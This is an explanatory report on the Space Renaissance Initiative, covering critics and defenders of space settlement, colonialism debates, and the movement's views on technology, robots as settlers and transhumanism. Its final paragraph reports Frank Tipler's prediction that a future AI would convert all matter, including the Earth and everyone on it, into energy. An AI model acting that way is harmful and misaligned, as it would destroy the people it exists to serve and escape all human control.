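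Finally, he complains that Torres ignores the dystopia already under way on a closed Earth, with its pandemic, climate change, mass migration and wars. But delaying space settlement would not stop anyone from treating a disease or cutting emissions. The complaint is convincing only to readers who already accept that the solution to these crises is in space.

### A stronger reply from Ćirković

SRI found a better defender in Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer who let it republish his reply to Torres. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) is as scathing as Autino about most critics of settlement, but he calls Torres's work serious and well researched and goes through its argument in detail.

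Ćirković's best point is that Torres treats Mars, the nearby stars and remote galaxies as if they raised the same problem. Within the Solar System messages take minutes or hours, so distance is no obstacle to a common government. Ćirković thinks that even the delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those of ancient empires, which is doubtful. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government stops working once messages take more than about three months to arrive. Messages to Mars arrive well within that limit, but a message to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take at least 4.2 years. On either view, Torres's argument hardly applies to the places that SRI wants to settle, and it is strange that Autino argued about the next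 million years without saying so.

Ćirković also doubts that anyone could fight a war between stars. Invaders would arrive after a long and expensive journey, while the defenders would have short supply lines and could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. This rules out plunder as a motive, but a civilisation that strikes out of fear does not need to occupy territory or carry anything home. Ćirković also suggests that future minds will outgrow aggression, because it is a product of natural selection. He leaves it to his opponents to prove that war has other causes, but the security dilemma is one such cause.

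Ćirković is more convincing about the largest weapons. Torres had imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. That leaves vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Ćirković regards it as pure speculation. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, gives a chance of about 25 per cent that an advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. That figure is little more than an informed guess, but it is hard to ignore when the possible harm is so great.

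A newer version of the danger argument relies on disasters of this kind and does not require a war. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, points out that the risk grows with the number of independent settlements. If each of *n* settlements has a probability *q* of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a million and ten million settlements, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent. Stone concludes that preventing this would require an extremely widespread and effective system of government. The argument is a good reason to be careful about settling other star systems, but not about settling the Moon.

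Ćirković develops Autino's complaint about diversity into an argument. New technology will also produce new kinds of people on Earth, where they will live closer together and can attack one another more easily. If diversity is too dangerous to allow in space, the same reasoning would rule it out on Earth, and preventing it would take a repressive state. He adds that the worst crimes in history, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a little unfair to Torres, whose argument depends on distance and weapons as well as diversity, but making people safer can do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok implies that we should accept this government, although the loss is about five times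 the gain.

Torres also assumes that no other technological civilisation exists. Ćirković replies that nobody knows this, and that if others do exist, humans who stay at home will leave the galaxy to them. If Torres is right about war, the Earth would also be an easy target. This is an argument against giving up settlement for ever, but a much weaker one against waiting a few centuries, which is very little time in the life of a galaxy.

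### Dangers closer to home

Deudney's objections are more awkward for SRI because many of them concern the Solar System. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that space has already made the world more dangerous by giving nuclear missiles a route to their targets. According to a critical review in the online magazine The Space Review, he puts settlement in the same category as nuclear war and wants humanity to avoid it, or at least to wait several centuries. Gottlieb lists the dangers Deudney sees: more violent wars, worse natural threats, weaker controls on risky technology, tyranny, new and alien kinds of people, and unforeseen "monsters".

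Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Gottlieb answers that bases around the Solar System would help defenders reach a threatening asteroid sooner. The bases would extend the method NASA tested in 2022, when its DART spacecraft changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing into it. But the low natural risk supports Deudney's side. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of about one in a hundred million a year for an impact that would wipe out humanity. Perfect defences could reduce the natural risk by no more than that, so even a very small chance of deliberate misuse would outweigh the benefit.

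Autino claimed in a 2020 newsletter that SRI had already "dismantled" Deudney's book, but added only that Deudney projects a claustrophobic terror onto the future. *Book review* (2023), by a blogger who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, makes a better objection. It praises most of the scholarship but finds little support for the prediction that Deudney's own policies would turn out better. Deudney does not oppose all space activity. Perkovich (2022) describes his alternative as an Earth-centred space programme with nuclear security among its main aims.

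Another reason for waiting does not depend on war. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources, because dividing them early might fix the distribution of power for a very long time. This is a serious challenge for a movement that wants to begin before 2030, and it raises the question of who would benefit.

### Colonists, settlers and Trantor

In its invitation to the 2021 congress, Space Renaissance (2021) called its members "the true space colonists" and said it was proud of the name. It still preferred "settlers" and "expansionists", because colonisers on Earth had ignored the rights of the people already there. It argued that space settlers would take nobody's land or freedom. The National Space Society also avoids "colony", but admits that "settlement" has some bad associations too.

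Historians use the term "settler colonialism" for cases such as North America and Australia, where newcomers stayed and displaced the inhabitants. *A Bright Future for Settler Colonialism?* presents plans for space as the completion of that history, because they promise settlers absolute sovereignty and a new civilisation. The ambitions are similar, but the great wrong of settler colonialism was what it did to the people already living there, and nobody lives on the Moon.

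Critics have a stronger case when they ask about people on Earth. The criminologists Collins and Rothe note that companies such as the East India Company helped build empires, and they find the same colonial reasoning in today's arguments for expansion by states and private firms. Perkovich sees little reason to expect that mining in space would reduce inequality, given the record of the countries and individuals now leading the effort. The philosopher Konrad Szocik asks who would get a place in a refuge beyond Earth. *We the Living*, a paper that develops points Ćirković published in 2023, replies that there is biologically only one humanity to save. That is true, but someone would still have to decide who gets a place in the refuge.

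SRI at least wants everyone who wishes to go to space to be able to. In its 2021 invitation, it also asks for civil rights in space and for guarantees like those airline passengers have. It does not explain who would enforce these protections in a settlement where workers depend on their employer for air.

Autino addressed the charge of colonialism in *Who Wants to Live on Planet Trantor?*, an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation's blog posted under his name on 30 June 2023. He defines colonialism as "rob and take home". Since the Solar System has no native intelligent beings, there is nobody to rob. He does oppose taking resources home, and calls it dangerous and harmful to bring them from the Moon, asteroids and Mars down to the Earth's surface. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* (1951), Trantor is the capital of a galactic empire, and a single city covers all its land. Autino's title suggests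 that he fears a similar fate for an Earth that imports without limit.

The definition is odd because it fits the trade in spices and opium better than the conquest of America, where many colonists did not intend to go home. If nobody owns an asteroid, a company that ships its metal to Earth has not robbed anyone. Autino's objection must be about the effects on the Earth, which makes it an environmental argument rather than one about colonialism.

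It is also hard to reconcile with what his movement has promised. The National Space Society's *The Space Renaissance Initiative*, a notice from before the London summit of April 2009, lists solar power from space and the use of asteroids as parts of the only way out of the recession. Bernasconi wrote that only the resources of space could lighten the burden on the biosphere. The positions are partly compatible on materials. The Initiative's 2009 press release proposed using asteroids to build things in space, and factories that moved there would stop polluting the Earth. But people on Earth would still want the factories' products, which would have to be brought down from space.

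Energy is the bigger problem, because Bernasconi relied mainly on power beamed from the Moon. If Autino's objection covers power as well as metal, he has ruled out most of the help space could give people who stay on Earth. If it covers only metal, he needs to explain why unlimited imports of power would be harmless, even though they would eventually heat the planet.

### Duties on Earth

Lollini (2022) writes in *Time of the End?* that the colonisation of Mars looks like an attempt to escape human responsibilities on Earth. He draws on the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who points out that the least hospitable place on the Earth's surface is far more hospitable than the best place on Mars. McKibben adds that settlers would have to live underground, which they could already do on Earth.

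In its 2021 invitation, SRI says its goal is to enlarge humanity's world, beginning with the Moon and the near-Earth asteroids, not to "abandon planet Earth". This is a good answer to the charge of escape, because people who hope to use space to help eight billion others are not running away from them. McKibben's comparison with Mars is less relevant to a movement that also wants large habitats with simulated gravity.

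Even if settlement is well intended, people who expect rescue from space may do less about problems on Earth, much as drivers with generous insurance may take less care. Deudney warns of this moral hazard, and that settlement would take money and effort from other work. The money is a minor issue at present. Ćirković cites an estimate that obesity costs the United States about twelve times as much each year as its space programme.

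Moral hazard is more worrying, and SRI's writers encourage it when they present expansion as the only lasting way to meet the United Nations' goals, as Autino did again in August 2023. Bernasconi wrote that 25 years of calls for new lifestyles and shared resources had not solved a single problem. But collective restraint has worked before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

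Gottlieb, who tentatively favours settlement, quotes a more careful position from James Schwartz and colleagues. They regard settlement as one of many tools for protecting humanity, not a replacement for reducing threats on Earth. SRI could accept that without giving up any of its programme, but it would have to stop telling governments that expansion is the only way.

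## What does the movement think of technology and AI?

SRI appears to have no official position on artificial intelligence, but Autino has written about technology since before the association existed. AI makes it harder to defend his ideas that people are civilisation's greatest wealth and that they must go to space themselves.

### The Electronic Age

Autino's 2002 paper includes a short theory of how electronics was changing work. He knew the field because his company made "hard real time" systems, which must respond within a fixed time, for the aerospace industry. He wrote that the Industrial Age had killed and exploited people on a terrible scale but had laid the technical basis for an "Electronic Age". In his account, big factories were disappearing, small companies were multiplying and workers were becoming entrepreneurs, so the old social classes were dissolving. He considered the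 repetitive factory job extinct and most of the remaining work more mental than manual, so he thought politicians who promised to fill the factories again were promising something impossible.

Autino was right about the move away from manual work in rich countries, but less right about entrepreneurs. In Italy, the self-employed have since fallen from more than a quarter of all workers to about a fifth. He half expected this. He asked whether the change was really happening and answered "of course not", because nobody can analyse a social process while it is going on.

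He also thought that technology needed a purpose. At the 2001 astronautical congress in Toulouse, space agencies complained that too few young engineers wanted to work for them, and most speakers blamed the school curriculum. Autino blamed the fashion for telecommunications, and added that technology without philosophy becomes "a barren land", which young people do not love. His view has some support, since SpaceX has attracted many young engineers with the stated aim of settling Mars.

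### Pay-For-Thinking

Autino's remedy for unemployment was a scheme he called "Pay-For-Thinking". An organisation would post a problem online for anyone in the world to solve. The three best solutions would earn contracts, the next ten sizeable cash prizes, and another hundred a prize for taking part. He wanted to try the method on a website for his own philosophy project. Once billions of people joined in, he expected them to make travel to orbit cheap within a few years, "maybe months".

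The drug company Eli Lilly had launched a site of this kind, InnoCentive, the year before. Prizes have also worked in spaceflight. In 2004 the $10 million Ansari X Prize went to the builders of SpaceShipOne, the first privately built craft to carry a person into space. But SpaceShipOne's backer had spent more than twice the prize money, and cheaper access to orbit, which was never held back mainly by a lack of clever ideas, took another decade of expensive building and testing.

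The scheme was a weak source of income from the start. Each problem pays 113 people. For eight billion people to win something once a year, organisations would have to post about 71 million problems, and nearly nine in ten winners would get only the participation prize. Giving everyone a contract would take about 2.7 billion problems.

AI models can now do much of the brainwork Autino had in mind, and they have already caused trouble for schemes like his. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because people were sending too many worthless reports written with AI. A prize for a hundred runners-up would invite even more worthless entries. Better models will give better answers, but most of the money will then probably go to people who can afford the most computing power. Organisations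 could still use Pay-For-Thinking to buy solutions, perhaps more cheaply than before, but it is hard to see how billions of people could live on it.

The same development weakens Autino's argument that people are wealth, because an undiscovered Einstein is a smaller economic loss if machines can do an Einstein's work. His claim that everyone has a right to be free and happy is a better reason to value people, since it does not depend on whether they are useful.

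### What SRI has published about AI

Space Renaissance International's clearest statement on technology and AI is in *The Brave and the Cowards* (2025), a December newsletter mainly about war and European rearmament. The newsletter accuses a new kind of "futurist" of a technocratic faith that goes far beyond "legitimate trust in science and technology". It says these futurists hold human beings in contempt and treat them as redundant, or even a burden, in an age of AI. It also calls the rise of AI only "supposedly unstoppable". The passage defends human worth but does not say how anyone should use or govern the technology.

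AI is missing from the places where an official position would most likely appear. The excerpts from the 2021 resolution that Foing and Autino (2021), in *Civilian Space Development has kicked-off*, sent to supporters deal with rockets, radiation, gravity, debris, lunar fuel and tourism. The announcements of the 2026 congress promote peace, art and a session for the young. Space Renaissance International's *We Speak For The Settlers!*, an undated newsletter, describes what the association wants from COPUOS: rules on who owns resources once someone has extracted them, and a permanent advisory role for private companies. (It also calls SRI a "Permanent Observer" there, although the status that the committee granted in 2024 was provisional.)

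At the committee's June 2026 session, Space Renaissance International's delegates watched an event on how AI and "digital twins", which are detailed computer models, can help planners prepare buildings and networks for disasters. This does not show that SRI endorses the technology. Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023) announce in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* that a "Space Renaissance" is under way, but they have no evident connection with SRI. They use the phrase for the general growth of activity in space, where they expect AI to be essential.

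SRI has oddly little to say, given that its programme seems to need a great deal of automation. Foing and Autino complained that ordinary civilians had still not flown, because the four private passengers who orbited the Earth on SpaceX's Inspiration4 flight in September 2021 had trained for months and studied more than 90 guides and manuals. But untrained passengers need a spacecraft that can fly itself and deal with most emergencies.

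### If machines can go, why send people?

Giulio Prisco, a blogger based in Hungary, has asked space enthusiasts this question more directly than anyone in SRI. He founded the Turing Church, a forum for ideas about technology and religion, and in Turing Church's *Robotheism?* (2025) he says he wrote a series of essays on the subject for the magazine Mindplex. He is a friend of SRI but not its spokesman. In *Space Renaissance talk*, Prisco thanks Autino for a conversation after an online lecture he gave for SRI, and invites his listeners to join.

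In *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (Mindplex, 2025), Prisco argues that robots with human-level intelligence would make better settlers than humans. They would need no air, water or food, would not suffer from isolation, and could work without sleep. If one were destroyed, a copy of its knowledge would survive elsewhere. He also expects such robots to be conscious, and therefore persons, so people on Earth could identify with them as they now do with astronauts. He calls them humanity's "mind children", a term from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

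He still recommends sending people, for two reasons. The robots may arrive later than he expects, so it is safer to start with today's technology. Crewed flights also inspire young people to become scientists and engineers, some of whom will build better AI. Both reasons are sensible, but they would no longer apply once the robots were good enough. In *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (Mindplex, 2025), he gives humans until about the end of this century to establish themselves across the Solar System, and expects machines to lead the way to the stars.

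Prisco posed the same question at a colloquium held in July 2025 by Terasem, a transhumanist movement founded by the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. According to the summary of the talks in Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, July 20, 2025* (2025), Frank White wanted robots to build large rotating habitats before people moved in. Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society and was due to speak at an SRI webinar in 2021, saw AI as a tool that would let small colonies do more, but also saw some danger that the colonists' minds would weaken. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi warned that full automation would deprive people of the chance to show courage. Stefano Vaj distinguished exploration, which means making discoveries, from expansion, which means enlarging the human presence.

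Vaj's distinction helps SRI accept that robots are usually the cheaper way to explore and still want people to live in space, because SRI has never regarded exploration as the goal. People at NASA have long said that robots cost less. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) reports that Adrian Hooke of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory pointed out about twenty years earlier that a fraction of the money for the space station would pay for an orbiter around every planet.

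However, not all of the movement's reasons for expanding into space require people to live there. Autino has not sorted them this way, so the table below is an inference from his writings and from Space Renaissance International's 2024 statement to the United Nations, which promises new jobs and an end to resource wars.

| Reason for expansion | Would machines be enough? |
|---|---|
| Energy and materials for a growing economy | Yes |
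| An end to wars over resources | Yes, if shortages are what cause them |
| Jobs in a new space industry | Partly, since people could build and direct the machines from Earth |
| Survival after a disaster on Earth | No, unless machines count as survivors |
| The new outlook that comes from seeing the Earth from orbit | No, but a short visit would do |
| Freedom for anyone who wishes to emigrate | No |

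Autino's argument for a duty to expand depends mostly on energy and materials, which machines could supply. Much of SRI's research programme would be unnecessary for this, because robots don't need simulated gravity or comfortable seats.

Autino could reply that if the resources of space must stay there, as he argued in his essay on Trantor, people will have to go there to enjoy them. But if he makes an exception for power beamed from the Moon, machines could run the power stations, and nobody would need to emigrate.

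Survival and freedom are stronger reasons to send people instead of robots, because a colony of robots would not save the human species or fulfil anyone's wish to live on Mars. The wish to emigrate is a reason to let people go, and perhaps to make the journey cheaper, but it doesn't make expansion a duty for everyone else.

### Space humanism and transhumanism

Many people who would happily leave space to machines are transhumanists. In *Posthumans in Space*, the physicist Janna Levin describes transhumanism as the belief that humans can and should transform themselves beyond the limits set by evolution. Autino is on good terms with transhumanists, and Terasem lists him as a speaker at its December 2022 colloquium, which marked fifty years since astronauts last left the Moon.

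Autino shares the transhumanists' relaxed attitude to changing the body. In his 2020 reply to Torres, he complained that Torres saw only danger in turning people into cyborgs, part human and part machine. Autino considered it an "added value" that would allow substantial growth in knowledge, culture and ethics, but he gave it only one sentence and didn't say which alterations he had in mind or how they would improve ethics. SRI's practical programme takes the opposite approach from the transhumanists' and tries to make space suit the human body, with gravity, shielding and greenery. One of Prisco's correspondents argued that adapting ourselves to the universe is far easier than adapting the universe to ourselves.

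The two philosophies are harder to tell apart on the question of who matters. Autino's 2002 specification put "intelligent life" first. SRI returned to the phrase in a webinar on 25 April 2021, held to prepare for that year's congress. Prisco moderated, and the panel included Autino, his co-founder Alberto Cavallo, who is a Buddhist, and the founders of two new space-centred belief systems, Cosmodeism and Astronism. The organisers asked whether space advocates should talk about spirituality at all, and how to avoid being mistaken for peddlers of "fake metaphysics".

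Space Renaissance International's announcement *Space Renaissance and Spirituality* (2021) describes spirituality as a characteristic human feeling that less intelligent species, which it says are not self-aware, cannot have. It links spirituality to reverence for life, and above all for intelligent life, the "highest expression of nature". The line between humans and other animals is less clear than this suggests, because some chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins seem to recognise themselves in mirrors.

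Machines are a bigger difficulty, because if self-awareness and intelligence deserve reverence, a self-aware machine would deserve it too, and one far more intelligent than any human might deserve more. SRI's writers could answer that a machine is not an expression of nature. But Prisco rejects that distinction, and quotes the astronomers Iosif Shklovsky and Carl Sagan, who thought the division between natural and artificial intelligence might eventually become meaningless. A humanist therefore needs a reason to put people first that doesn't depend on their intelligence, self-awareness or natural origin.

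In 2002 Autino wrote that all living people, "not an abstract concept of Humanity", have a right to "genetic continuation". Robots cannot satisfy that right, however wise they are. In 2020 he looked forward to many intelligent species, all descended from *Homo sapiens*. He has apparently never discussed machine successors directly, but on this evidence he would not accept them as a substitute for human descendants. Prisco would accept them, though he hopes that humans and machines will eventually merge. In the first of his Mindplex essays he writes of the mind children that "the universe belongs to them".

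At the 2025 colloquium, the physicist Frank Tipler took the idea of machine successors much further. He predicted that a future AI would convert all matter, including the Earth and everyone on it, into energy and then bring the dead back to life in a computer simulation.
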